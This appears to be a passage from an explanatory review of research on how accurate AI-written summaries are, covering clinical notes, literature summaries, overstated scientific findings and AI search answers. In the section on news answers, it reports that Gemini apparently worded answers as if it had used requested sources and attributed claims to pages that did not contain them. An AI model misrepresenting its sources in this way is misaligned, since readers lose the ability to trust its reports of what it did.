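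Doctors' summaries also contain errors. In *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), 22 doctors judged doctors' and LLM summaries of 100 hospital stays without knowing which was which. They rated the overall quality as similar and had no preference, but the LLM's summaries had more errors and a higher average harm score (0.84 against 0.36). According to the trade magazine Healthcare Innovation, the extra errors were mostly omissions and inaccuracies, and the doctors' summaries were just as likely as the LLM's to contain hallucinations. Some of the doctors' "hallucinations" may have been true details that they remembered but nobody had written down.

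### The tool that "hallucinates 12% of the time"

Bodanki and colleagues collected 706 summaries that IP Insights had written for 445 hospital encounters. Their automatic detector individually checked 40,452 statements from 671 of the summaries and flagged 11.79% of the statements, or about 7 of the 60 in an average summary. Unless the errors were heavily concentrated in a few summaries, most summaries contained at least one, so saying the tool was wrong 12% of the time understates the problem.

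Some of the statements the detector flagged may not be hallucinations. Bodanki and colleagues validated it on five summaries, where it agreed with doctors on 96.95% of 295 statements, leaving nine disagreements. Extrapolated to the other summaries, these disagreements would put the true hallucination rate closer to 9% if all nine were false alarms, or closer to 15% if all nine were missed hallucinations. Five summaries are also too few to show how well the detector works on unusual records.

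The choice of unit doesn't explain why this rate is eight times that of Asgari and colleagues. A sentence can contain several statements, so recounting their notes by statement would probably lower their 1.47% and widen the gap. Three other differences seem more important:

- The source was larger. Each of the consultation notes came from one conversation of about 110 sentences, whereas IP Insights had to draw on a hospital record, in which notes by different people may repeat or contradict each other.
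- Two doctors checked each consultation note, and a senior doctor settled disagreements. An automatic detector may reject inferences that a doctor would accept.
- Asgari and colleagues were refining their prompts as they went, and their total includes the improved versions.

Yesil Science also reports that IP Insights used an average of only 5.8% of the available notes, and concludes that it ignored more than 94% of the record. These figures don't show how often the summaries left out something important. Hospital records contain many routine and repetitive notes, so a good summary could leave most of them unused, but a summary that does this could also miss an allergy recorded once, years ago. Measuring omissions would require listing the facts that a doctor needed and checking whether each summary contained them.

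The tool was also inconsistent. Bodanki and colleagues compared 385 pairs of original and regenerated summaries, and only 37.9% of the pairs had the same meaning. *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings*, a 2024 test of ChatGPT-4, found large differences in the number and kind of errors when the model wrote up the same consultation three times. On average, 86% of its errors were omissions. A researcher who regenerates a summary after checking it has to check the new version too.

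### Ten headache specialists against three models

In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization*, Lozano, Ihara and colleagues (2026) compared three LLMs with ten headache specialists from academic centres who had each published at least three review articles. Each specialist answered one clinical question in 200 to 300 words with references. Claude Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 answered the same ten questions in early 2025. Each specialist then graded all four answers to five questions they had not answered themselves, without knowing who wrote which answer. They scored correctness by starting from 10 and taking off a point for each flaw, and scored completeness the same way.

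This test involved searching as well as summarising. The models worked from abstracts they had found on PubMed, a database of medical papers, while the specialists could draw on full papers and their own experience. A model might have missed an important point because it never found the relevant paper.

The specialists' answers scored significantly higher than GPT-4o's on every measure, but none of their differences from Sonnet's was statistically significant. The table's last column gives rough 95% intervals for the differences, calculated from the published p-values by assuming they come from paired t-tests.

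| Measure | Specialists | Sonnet | Difference | p-value | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 9.14 | 9.12 | 0.02 | 0.947 | −0.58 to 0.62 |
| Completeness | 8.86 | 8.40 | 0.46 | 0.130 | −0.14 to 1.06 |
| Usefulness | 8.14 | 7.34 | 0.80 | 0.057 | −0.02 to 1.62 |

A non-significant result means that chance could plausibly produce a difference this large even if there were no real one, but it doesn't mean that the two are equal. On correctness, the specialists lost 43 points over 50 gradings and Sonnet lost 44. The interval includes differences of about half a flaw per answer in either direction, so the result rules out only a large gap. On completeness, the interval runs from a slight advantage for Sonnet to the specialists avoiding one more omission per answer. To show that Sonnet was as good, Lozano and colleagues would have had to decide beforehand what difference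 was too small to matter, then collect enough data for the whole interval to fit inside that margin.

Even these intervals are probably too narrow. Each writer's 50 gradings cover only ten answers, and five people who grade the same answer will often notice the same flaw. A different set of ten questions could give noticeably different averages.

The cut-off for significance is also somewhat arbitrary. The specialists' 0.58-point lead over Llama on correctness (p = 0.059) counts as non-significant, while their 0.60-point lead over GPT-4o on completeness (p = 0.025) counts as significant.

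Sonnet and the specialists scored nearly the same for correctness but made different kinds of error. Sonnet lost 0.30 points per answer for invented content and none for invented references, which leaves about 0.58 for misinterpreting the literature. The specialists lost only 0.18 for misinterpretation, and most of their lost points were for content that graders thought unsupported. Some of this may have been clinical opinion given without a reference, which several graders said they valued. Sonnet's pattern is more worrying for someone who wants to know what the papers found, because a misread paper still comes with a real reference.

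Graders preferred the specialist's answer in 26 of 50 cases, about twice as often as if they had chosen at random among the four answers. They correctly identified the human answer in 32 of 50 cases, so part of the preference may have been for a recognisably human style. In their comments, they praised answers that combined the evidence and gave useful doses instead of listing findings. One grader correctly identified the specialist's answer but thought GPT-4o's might be more useful because it gave dosing ranges.

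### Books, papers and other long documents

Summaries of books are harder to check because the checker has to know the book. *FABLES* (2024) relied on hired readers who had already read a recent book for pleasure. The Decoder reports that they checked 3,158 claims from summaries of 26 books. Later researchers have often used automatic scoring instead. In one such test, *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025), between 15% and 67% of summary sentences counted as faithful, depending on the model and the kind of content, far fewer than in tests on short texts. GPT-4o did best. Sentences unrelated to the book's key facts were the least reliable.

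Long documents were still a problem in 2026. *Too Long, Didn't Model* (2026) tested seven leading models on novels, covering plot summaries, the fictional world and the passage of time. None kept a stable understanding beyond 64,000 tokens, or roughly 50,000 English words. Most research papers are much shorter than that, but many books and inquiry reports are longer.

*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough recent comparison of LLM summaries with human ones. It tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Chinese models between March and May 2026. The sources were Chinese web novels, research papers, sets of news articles, recorded academic talks and EU laws in 24 languages. Three raters compared each human summary with the five models' versions, without knowing that any of the six was human. To qualify, raters had to pass a test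 of agreement with experts, which 620 of 787 candidates failed.

The raters scored the human summaries higher for faithfulness and informativeness, by 0.17 to 0.51 points on a five-point scale, but found GPT's and Claude's summaries more coherent. Liu and colleagues think this is why earlier studies that asked only for an overall preference often favoured models, since a coherent summary can make a good impression even if it leaves things out.

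The gap between human and LLM summaries was wider for longer papers. Liu and colleagues split the research papers into three groups by length and compared scores from LLM judges. Human summaries' lead in faithfulness rose from 0.26 points for the shortest papers to 0.57 for the longest, and their lead in informativeness rose from 0.18 to 0.54. Liu and colleagues connect this with LLMs' known tendency to lose information from the middle of a long input. The models' summaries also followed the order of the source more closely, whereas human writers rearranged and condensed the material more.

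There are two reasons to be careful with these results. Paid raters probably didn't read every long novel closely enough to judge a summary of it. And the human "summaries" of research papers were news articles for the general public, which often add background. When Liu and colleagues used automatic checkers to compare claims with the source alone, the news articles scored 0.69 and the five models scored between 0.72 and 0.75. Human summaries still scored higher for the other four kinds of text. So the models' summaries of research papers may be more faithful to the source, even though judges preferred the human versions.

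Liu and colleagues also paid people to write 120 new summaries, because the models might have seen the existing human ones in training. The writers had up to two hours for each summary and could not use AI tools. With the new summaries, the human lead over the models in faithfulness and informativeness grew on all five kinds of text.

Liu and colleagues then asked the five models to write an abstract of *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* itself, which none of them could have seen in training. The prompt told them to preserve quantities and add no claims of their own. Every abstract contained at least one error:

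- Claude named the wrong statistic for agreement between raters and counted eight linguistic measures instead of seven.
- Gemini changed the name of a fact-checking method, FaStFact, to FactCheck.
- GPT reported that Claude had the smallest gap to human summaries, when the paper reports this of GPT.
- Qwen gave a range of scores for one method that appears nowhere in the paper.
- Kimi singled out GPT and Claude as nearly identical in style, which the paper doesn't do.

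Liu and colleagues list eight errors, but one of them is doubtful. They fault Gemini for writing that models' bias towards their own work inflates the models' scores for informativeness and faithfulness. Liu and colleagues' own figures show this effect, since the human lead on both measures shrank for all five models when each model's judgements of its own summaries were included. The other seven errors are small and would do little harm to someone deciding whether to read the paper, but several would be embarrassing in a literature review.

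These studies can't clearly show how much models have improved since 2024, because none tests old and new models on the same long documents with expert readers. *Faithful by Design* (2026) did compare GPT-4o, from 2024, with the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on summaries of clinical trials. Across 51 outputs, a single annotator gave an average score of 1.55 out of 3 for avoiding unsupported claims, and all three models did poorly on an automatic check of whether the source supported the summary. Newer models therefore still make these errors, but one annotator's scores are weak evidence of how often.

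A good summary of a famous text may come from the model's memory rather than from the text itself. *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026) compared summaries of 25 well-known books that GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote from the full text with ones they wrote from memory. The summaries from the full text were usually better, but for *Hamlet*, *Ulysses*, *The Divine Comedy* and *The Count of Monte Cristo*, the ones from memory were often better. *Hamlet* is shorter than most novels, so length can't be the only reason. Scholars should not expect the same quality for unusual editions or obscure manuscripts, because the model has learned little about them.

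### What raises or lowers the error rate

Longer summaries have more room for errors. *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (2025) found that hallucinations concentrate towards the end of long summaries, such as those of 800 words. A reader with time to check only part of such a summary should therefore include the end. Asking for a shorter summary reduces the number of unsupported claims but leaves out more of the source, so it helps only if the reader needs just the main points.

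Texts full of numbers and similar-sounding names are riskier to summarize. In *Faithful by Design*, factual accuracy, which covered numerical results, scored second lowest, at 2.29 out of 3. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* tested small models on reports of operations to remove blood clots from the brain and found hallucination rates of 23% to 25%. Three quarters of the hallucinations concerned the side of the body or the name of the vessel that the surgeons had reopened. Such mistakes are easy to check, but a sentence with the wrong side or vessel still reads normally.

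The subject probably matters too, but its effect is hard to isolate because studies in different fields also use different models, prompts and definitions of an error. Even within medicine, results may not carry over from one hospital to another. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* cites a review in which only two of 30 studies of medical summaries tested the model on data from another institution or group of patients.

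Changing the prompt can make a large difference, especially to omissions. Asgari and colleagues tried different prompts on sets of 25 consultations. In one revision, they told GPT-4 to preserve quantities, record which symptoms the patient did not have, and write "unknown" where information was missing. Major omissions fell from 24 to 10 and major hallucinations from 4 to 1. In the earlier prompt, they had warned the model that every decision was a matter of life or death, so specific instructions seem to work better than urgent ones. In another series of prompts, they asked for output in fixed fields, and major omissions fell from 61 to 0. Some of this improvement may not carry over to new material, because they refined the prompts on the same consultations they used to test them.

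Liu and colleagues found smaller effects with newer models. Raters judged the human summary more faithful 74% of the time when the model's prompt was a single sentence, and 68% when it gave detailed guidance. Asking each model to check its draft against the source and revise it lowered this to 64%. They used only 120 documents for these comparisons, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

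Breaking the work into steps can help or hurt. Liu and colleagues had the models list the three to five most important claims, with evidence, before writing, which slightly improved both faithfulness and informativeness. But when Asgari and colleagues had GPT-4 list the facts in a transcript and then write notes from that list, the notes had 47 major omissions and 25 major hallucinations, against 24 and 4 with a structured prompt. GPT-4 probably carried errors and omissions from the list into the notes because it was no longer working from the transcript. It seems safer to keep the source in the prompt at every step.

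Prompts for summarising sources that contain false claims need a further instruction. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examines how models silently override what a document says. One of its prompts tells the model to report only what the document states, without adding its own knowledge or judging whether a claim is true. That wording would suit a historian summarising an old medical treatise, because the summary should keep the author's mistakes.

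## Do summaries of research papers overstate the findings?

LLM summaries often state findings more broadly than the papers do, but some of the broadening is a change of tense or phrasing that may not mislead anyone. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) collected 4,900 summaries from ten models. Most were summaries of 200 abstracts, half from medical journals such as *The Lancet* and half from science journals such as *Nature*. The other 600 were of 100 full-length articles on clinical studies. They chose four of the models in January 2024 and tested six newer ones in March 2025.

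### Three markers of a broader claim

Two coders looked for three kinds of wording in what each text said about its results, and classed a conclusion as generalised if it contained at least one. The examples are real.

| Marker | Abstract | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Generic: a present-tense claim about a whole category, with no quantity such as "some" or "75%" | Among patients having a hip or knee replaced, aspirin "resulted in a significantly higher rate" of blood clots than enoxaparin | "Enoxaparin is more effective than aspirin" at preventing clots after these operations (LLaMA 3.3) |
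| Present tense instead of past | Coffee with caffeine "did not result in significantly more" premature heartbeats | Coffee with caffeine "does not significantly increase" them (ChatGPT-3.5) |
| Recommendation instead of description | The results support "the use of the Mediterranean diet in secondary prevention" | The diet "should be considered as a preferred dietary approach" for heart patients (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |

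The coding was fairly reliable. A third coder, who didn't know where the texts came from, checked 100 of them and agreed well with the other two coders (kappa of 0.79 to 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement).

But the method only records whether a text has a generalised conclusion, so it misses any further broadening when the abstract already has one. The invented abstract on light therapy ends "Light therapy may lengthen sleep in older adults with mild insomnia". The coders would have classed this as generalised because it is in the present tense and has no quantity, and hedges like "may" don't exempt a claim. A summary that changed "older adults with mild insomnia" to "people with insomnia" would therefore not have counted as an overgeneralisation.

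The science journals were a problem because 88 of their 100 abstracts already had generalised conclusions. Only 20 of the 100 medical abstracts did, and Peters and Chin-Yee tested the newer models only on medical abstracts.

### Results for the ten models

The table gives the percentage of summaries of the medical abstracts that had generalised conclusions. The simple prompt just asked for a summary. The step-by-step prompt told the model to take a deep breath and work through the problem in steps, and the accuracy prompt told it not to introduce inaccuracies.

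| Model | Simple | Step-by-step | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 19 | – | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | – | – |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | – | – |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51 | – | – |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |

Peters and Chin-Yee calculated the overgeneralisation rate by taking the percentage of summaries with generalised conclusions and subtracting the 20% of abstracts that already had them. For DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3, the rates range from 26% (DeepSeek, simple prompt) to 73% (LLaMA 3.3, accuracy prompt). Only 80 abstracts could be overgeneralised, so with that prompt LLaMA 3.3 overgeneralised 73 of those 80, or 91%.

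The summaries by the Claude models and GPT-3.5 did not differ significantly from the abstracts, but these models may still overgeneralise, especially Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose summaries had generalised conclusions twice as often as the abstracts. The draft of the paper lists 22 abstracts that Claude 3.7 Sonnet broadened and 2 that it narrowed. McNemar's test, which compares changes in the two directions, gives p < 0.001 on those counts. The paper's regression gives p = 0.064, perhaps because it also estimates the effects of prompts, temperature and retesting. ChatGPT-4.5, whose summaries had generalised conclusions about as often, counts as significantly different at p = 0.047, although this misses the stricter threshold of 0.025 that Peters and Chin-Yee set to allow for multiple tests. Both models probably overgeneralised, but much less than LLaMA 3.3.

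Peters and Chin-Yee also conclude that newer models tend to do worse. This is true of LLaMA, and of ChatGPT-4o compared with GPT-4 Turbo, but ChatGPT-4.5 did better than either. Part of the difference could also be because they tested most of the newer models through chat websites, where the company may add hidden instructions, and the older ones largely through direct access.

### Why the odds ratios sound so large

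According to Peters and Chin-Yee, LLaMA 3.3's summaries were 39 times more likely than the abstracts to contain generalised conclusions. In the everyday sense of "likely" this is impossible, because 39 times 20% is 780%. The figure is an odds ratio. The odds of something are the share of cases where it happens divided by the share where it doesn't:

- For the abstracts, 20 / 80 = 0.25.
- For LLaMA 3.3 with the simple prompt, 89 / 11 = 8.1.

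The raw odds ratio is about 32 (8.1 divided by 0.25), and the regression adjusts it to 39. The percentage itself rose by a factor of about 4.5. Odds ratios are close to ratios of percentages when both percentages are small, but they grow rapidly as the larger percentage approaches 100%.

The most quoted result is that LLM summaries were "nearly five times" as likely as human ones to contain broad generalisations. That figure is an odds ratio (4.85, with a 95% interval from 3.06 to 7.70). If 30% of the human summaries contained broad generalisations, for example, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that 68% of the LLM summaries did, a little over twice as many.

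This comparison used the 100 clinical articles and their expert-written summaries from *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. Four of the six sets of LLM summaries came from GPT-4 Turbo, one from ChatGPT-4o and one from DeepSeek. The odds ratios behind the average differed widely, at about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo through direct access, 17 for ChatGPT-4o and 29 for DeepSeek. Peters and Chin-Yee didn't include Claude, so the result doesn't show that experts would do better than every model.

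The experts' summaries didn't differ significantly from the articles. Other human writers are less careful, as Wührl and colleagues' study of news reports and tweets shows.

### Do 2026 models still overstate findings?

Nobody seems to have repeated this coding on 2026 models. In the blog post *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch describes trying the three prompts on Peters and Chin-Yee's own article with ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The generalisations did not reliably appear, but he acknowledges that one article is a very small test.

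*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a replication, but it measures certainty instead of scope. Models rewrote texts, and GPT-5.4-mini judged whether the original or the new version sounded more confident. It judged each pair twice, in both orders, without being told which text was the original.

Five models, including GPT-5.4-nano and Claude Haiku 4.5, paraphrased 500 abstracts and summarised each in one sentence. Depending on the model, 15% to 25% of the claims changed in certainty, and increases were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases. Belem and colleagues call this initial evidence because they haven't checked their automated certainty ratings against human ratings on texts longer than a sentence.

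They tested larger models only on single sentences. The table shows the results of asking these models to rewrite a scientific finding for *The New York Times*.

| Model | Certainty changed | Certainty increased |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 32% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 70% | 50% |

GPT-5.4 made findings sound less certain twice as often as it made them sound more certain, so not every model tends to overstate findings. The prompt also encourages a journalistic style, and a researcher who asks for a plain summary might get less distortion. However, the same judge found a change in only 24% of the versions by human journalists. The journalists had different instructions and more context, so the comparison is rough.

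Most of the changes were slight. When Belem and colleagues counted only clear changes in the news task, the rates for the five smaller models fell from 44–75% to 4–16%. People also disagree about slight changes. The study's 129 human raters agreed only weakly (Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.25), although GPT-5.4-mini's ratings matched the average human rating better than a typical rater's did.

Summaries overstate findings partly because hedges such as "may" and "the evidence suggests" are easy to cut when shortening a text. But shortening can't be the only cause, because several models made about half of the news sentences more certain even when they hardly changed the length.

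Repeated rewriting can make overstatement worse. With chest X-ray reports, Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of sentences more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five. In one chain of paraphrases, the wording went from saying that fluid "could be" around the lungs to saying that it "may be present", and then that it was present. With scientific findings, though, most of the change came in the first rewrite. A researcher who summarises summaries should still check the wording of a claim in the original papers.

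### Asking for accuracy and lowering the temperature

In Peters and Chin-Yee's tests, asking for accuracy made most models overgeneralise more. Across all models, the accuracy prompt nearly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion (odds ratio 1.90, 95% interval 1.11 to 3.26). DeepSeek's overgeneralisation rate rose from 26% to 67%, and ChatGPT-4o's from 45% to 60%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the exception, with its rate falling from 11% to 4%. The 4% is a net figure, since Claude broadened 8 abstracts and narrowed 4 when given the accuracy prompt.

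Peters and Chin-Yee tentatively suggest that mentioning inaccuracies may make them more likely, much as telling people not to think of a pink elephant makes them think of one. A simpler possibility is that the prompt didn't ask for the right thing. Most people wouldn't call changing "reduced" to "reduces" an inaccuracy, so a model could follow the instruction and still use the present tense. That would explain why the prompt didn't help, but not why it made the summaries worse.

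Belem and colleagues got better results by naming what the model should preserve. They added instructions to preserve the meaning, then not to hallucinate, then to preserve the degree of certainty. Together these cut the share of paraphrases with changed certainty from 51% to 40%, and of news versions from 64% to 42%. Only the instruction about certainty brought increases and decreases roughly into balance. These changes help someone analysing a whole corpus, but they help less with a single paper, because about 40% of the sentences still changed in certainty.

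The evidence is contradictory on temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. At 0, the model picks the most probable next token each time. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower at 0 than at 0.7. For example, if half of the summaries had generalised conclusions at 0.7, 19% would at 0. Only 400 of their 4,900 summaries used temperature 0.

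Belem and colleagues found the opposite for certainty. Setting the temperature to 0 increased distortion by 9% to 20%, mostly by making claims more confident. This makes sense if the confident wording is the most probable one, because a model at temperature 0 always produces its most probable wording. The two studies used different models and measured different things, so both results could be right. Together, they don't support a general rule that temperature 0 is safer, and many chat websites don't let users change the setting.

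### Broader wording or wrong conclusions?

News coverage made the results sound worse. *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, a news item from Peters's own university, Utrecht, says that LLMs produce "inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases. PsyPost's headline, *AI chatbots often misrepresent scientific studies and newer models may be worse*, makes a similar claim. But the 73% is for one model with one prompt, and it counts summaries worded more broadly than the original texts. Peters and Chin-Yee did not test whether the broader claims were false. They used the original texts only as a baseline for the summaries, and write that they did not assess whether the generalisations in those texts were warranted.

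The overgeneralisations range from harmless to serious. Most researchers would probably accept "coffee does not significantly increase" premature heartbeats as a fair report of a trial where it did not. LLaMA 3.3's summary of a diabetes trial is more worrying. The abstract reported that a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of dulaglutide was better than placebo at controlling blood sugar over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, and that it had no effect on body mass index. The summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for controlling blood sugar in this group. It left out the doses and the length of the trial, which a doctor would want to know, and added a claim about safety that wasn't in the conclusion it was summarising. The method counts each of these summaries as one overgeneralisation.

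Grawitch argues that abstracts are the wrong standard for judging summaries, because researchers write them to be brief and defensible, whereas readers expect a summary to explain what a finding means, which involves some generalising. Researchers also generalise in their own discussion sections. Peters and Chin-Yee answer that someone who asks only for a summary should get what the text says. For research use they have the better argument, since a researcher who wants an interpretation can ask for one, but can't tell from the summary alone which generalisations the model added. Grawitch is right, though, that the study can't separate exaggeration from reasonable inference.

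*Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such wording affects readers. The study's 432 participants read research conclusions in one of three forms: as a generic ("Statins reduce the risk..."), in the past tense, or with a hedge such as "might". They rated how widely each conclusion applied, on a five-point scale from "only to the people studied" to "all people". Past-tense versions scored 0.36 points lower than generics and hedged ones 0.30 lower, so the wording made a modest difference.

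Readers' backgrounds mattered about as much. Psychologists rated the generics 0.32 points lower than laypeople did, and biomedical researchers 0.48 lower. ChatGPT-5 rated them 0.25 points higher than laypeople, and DeepSeek-V3.1 0.53 higher. ChatGPT-5 also rated the generics one point more credible than laypeople did.

Peters and colleagues then asked people and models which wording would best report a statistically significant result of medium size. ChatGPT-5 chose "XYZ is an effective treatment" 52% of the time, compared with 6% of the people who stated a preference. Most people (64%) preferred "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment". DeepSeek chose the generic wording, without "this study suggests", only 4% of the time, even though it had rated generics as applying more widely than ChatGPT-5 had. A model's ratings of isolated sentences are therefore a poor guide to how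 it will phrase a summary.

The study also casts some doubt on Peters and Chin-Yee's recommendation that models report results in the past tense. Laypeople still thought past-tense findings applied widely, while psychologists and biomedical researchers lowered their ratings much more. Past-tense summaries should therefore work better for specialists than for the public.

### When the abstract itself overstates the finding

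A summary that matches the abstract exactly can still overstate the paper's findings, because the abstract may state them more strongly than the discussion does. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (Thelwall, 2026) used the model GPT-OSS 120B to rate how strongly about 14,000 articles from eight journals stated their main result in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusions. In six of the journals, the claim was weakest in the discussion. In the humanities and social science journals, it was about equally strong in all three sections.

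This seems to contradict Grawitch's point that discussions go further than abstracts, but researchers can speculate about wider implications in a discussion while being more careful about the main result. Thelwall relied on one model's ratings without a human check, and MDPI published all eight journals. He argues that human ratings were unnecessary because he wanted to know how an LLM would interpret the texts. That is reasonable for his question, but it leaves open whether human readers would also find the abstracts overconfident.

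The evidence is better for clinical trials, where researchers have long checked abstracts for spin. *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (2026) cites audits of trials that failed to confirm their hypothesis, which found spin in 47% to 71% of abstracts, depending on the field. One recognised form of spin is extending a treatment's effects to people unlike those studied.

In *Caught in the Web of Words*, Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested how 22 older LLMs responded to spin in 30 abstracts of cancer trials with non-significant main results. They used the original abstracts and versions that researchers had rewritten to remove the spin. In an earlier experiment, human experts had rated the treatments' benefit 0.71 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 10, after reading the versions with spin. All 22 models showed a larger gap between the two versions than the experts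 did.

The models also passed the spin on when they wrote plain-language summaries. Three LLM judges rated the treatments 2.5 to 4.3 points more beneficial when the summary came from an abstract with spin. Human readers might react less strongly, since the judges are easily swayed by spin. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the judges, could tell which abstracts contained spin 97% of the time when Yun and colleagues asked it directly, but it still rated the treatments higher when it read summaries of those abstracts.

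## How reliable are summaries of sources the AI finds itself?

When an AI tool searches for its own sources, most of its links lead to real pages on the right subject. But the pages often don't support the claims attached to them, and the tool misses much of the relevant literature. It can also make any of the mistakes that models make with a supplied document.

Searching adds four steps, and each can go wrong in its own way. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC studied how AI assistants answer questions about the news. These examples come from the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025):

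- Finding sources. The tool can read only what its searches return and what websites let it open, so it may miss relevant work. Perplexity reported that the Portuguese broadcaster RTP had no information on why people hate Tesla, although RTP had published articles about it.
- Selecting them. Some of the results are out of date, biased or meant as jokes. Copilot wrote that a vaccine trial for bird flu was under way in Oxford and cited a BBC article from 2006.
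- Combining them. The Finnish broadcaster Yle found that assistants merged articles from different dates into one misleading account. In a literature review, the equivalent is turning two studies with conflicting results into one confident claim.
- Citing them. Perplexity claimed that the German news programme Tagesschau describes Viktor Orbán's rule as authoritarian and illiberal. The Tagesschau page it cited doesn't.

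A reader who opens the links can catch a bad citation and often a poor source, but can't tell from the answer what the search missed.

### News answers from four assistants

Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries judged more than 3,000 AI answers in 14 languages. The main results cover 2,709 answers to 30 shared questions, such as "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" Of these answers, 45% had at least one significant issue. Sourcing was a significant problem in 31%, accuracy in 20%, and lack of context in 14%. In total, 81% had at least one issue, significant or minor.

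The broadcasters used the free versions of the assistants in late May and early June 2025. The table gives the percentage of answers with significant issues.

| Assistant | Default model | Any issue | Sourcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76 | 72 |
| Copilot | Not stated | 37 | 15 |
| ChatGPT | GPT-4o | 36 | 24 |
| Perplexity | Not stated | 30 | 15 |

Gemini was no less accurate than the other assistants, which all had major accuracy problems in 18% to 22% of answers. Its 76% problem rate came mostly from how it presented sources. In 42% of its answers, it gave no link to any specific page. In 54%, it made claims about its sources that were wrong or impossible to verify, which no other assistant did in more than 4% of answers. For example, Gemini attributed an explanation of the Los Angeles fires to CBC News and then gave five links, none of them to CBC.

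The prompts may have contributed, since each began with a request such as "Use CBC News sources where possible". The EBU suspects that Gemini only worded its answers as if it had followed this request. Most of Gemini's answers were therefore unsuitable for citing, but that doesn't mean that most were false. When the EBU announced the results, it claimed that AI "routinely misrepresents news content". The 20% figure for accuracy supports that claim better than the 45% figure does.

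Of the 1,053 answers that contained direct quotes, 12% had significant problems with those quotes. In one answer about a Birmingham refuse workers' strike, Perplexity seems to have invented two quotations and reworded a third. The assistants did worst on fast-changing stories. Excluding sourcing problems, 47% of answers about the Myanmar earthquake's death toll had a significant issue, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

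The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024. Among answers that BBC journalists judged, the share with a significant issue fell from 51% in that round to 37% in the new one. With 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second, chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop (a rough 95% interval is 6 to 22 points). The fall in accuracy problems, from 31% to 25%, could be chance. Copilot's sourcing problems fell from 27% to 10%, while Gemini's stayed at about 47%. The BBC had used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity in the first round, so the improvement might have been larger if both rounds had used the same versions. The methods also changed slightly.

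The journalists worked for organisations that were losing readers to AI assistants, and the EBU was calling for regulation. The journalists also had to decide for themselves what was "significant". These are reasons to give more weight to the specific errors than to the exact percentages.

### Google's AI Overviews

AI Overviews are the summaries that Google shows above its search results. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, collected 7,583 of them from searches that were trending in March and April 2026. Using the model Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, they split the overviews into 98,020 claims and checked each claim against the pages that the overview cited. The pages didn't support 11.0% of the claims, or about one in nine:

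- 7.0% of the claims appeared in none of the cited pages.
- 2.7% contradicted a cited page.
- 1.4% concerned something on which the cited pages disagreed. One overview dated the film *Good Grief* to 2024, when one cited page said 2024 and another 2023.

In 58% of the overviews, at least one claim was unsupported. The overviews averaged about 13 claims each. If each claim had independently had an 11% chance of being unsupported, about 78% of the overviews would have contained at least one such claim (1 − 0.89^13), so the errors were somewhat clustered.

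The 11% may be too high, because Xu and colleagues didn't read cited pages on social media and video sites. If those pages supported every claim they might have supported, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Some weather pages had also changed by the time the researchers saved them. Grok seems to have checked the claims accurately. Two people reviewed 100 of its verdicts and agreed with 98, and in the other two Grok had overstated the support.

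Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, got a much worse result with 3,611 health questions in September 2026. They checked 12,175 statements that had citations, and their classifier found support for only 47.1%. A hand check of 100 statements showed that the classifier was too strict. It accepted 51 of the 67 statements that people considered supported, and 3 of the 33 that people rejected. Correcting for this works in the same way as for a hallucination rate:

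(0.471 − 3/33) / (51/67 − 3/33) = 0.567

About 57% of the cited statements had support, though the 95% interval is wide (45% to 69%) because the hand-checked sample was small. Of all statements in the overviews, 21% were factual claims with no citation.

Xu and colleagues found that 11% of claims lacked support, while Agnoli and colleagues found 43%, probably mainly because they tested support differently. Xu and colleagues accepted a claim if any page cited in the overview supported it. Agnoli and colleagues checked only the pages cited for that statement, so a correct claim with the wrong link would fail. Their questions were also longer and more complex than typical searches, and they used a different checker. The subject probably doesn't explain the gap, because health had the highest support rate of any topic in the study by Xu and colleagues (95%), though that figure is based on only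 74 overviews. The 43% figure is more relevant to a researcher who wants to cite the linked page.

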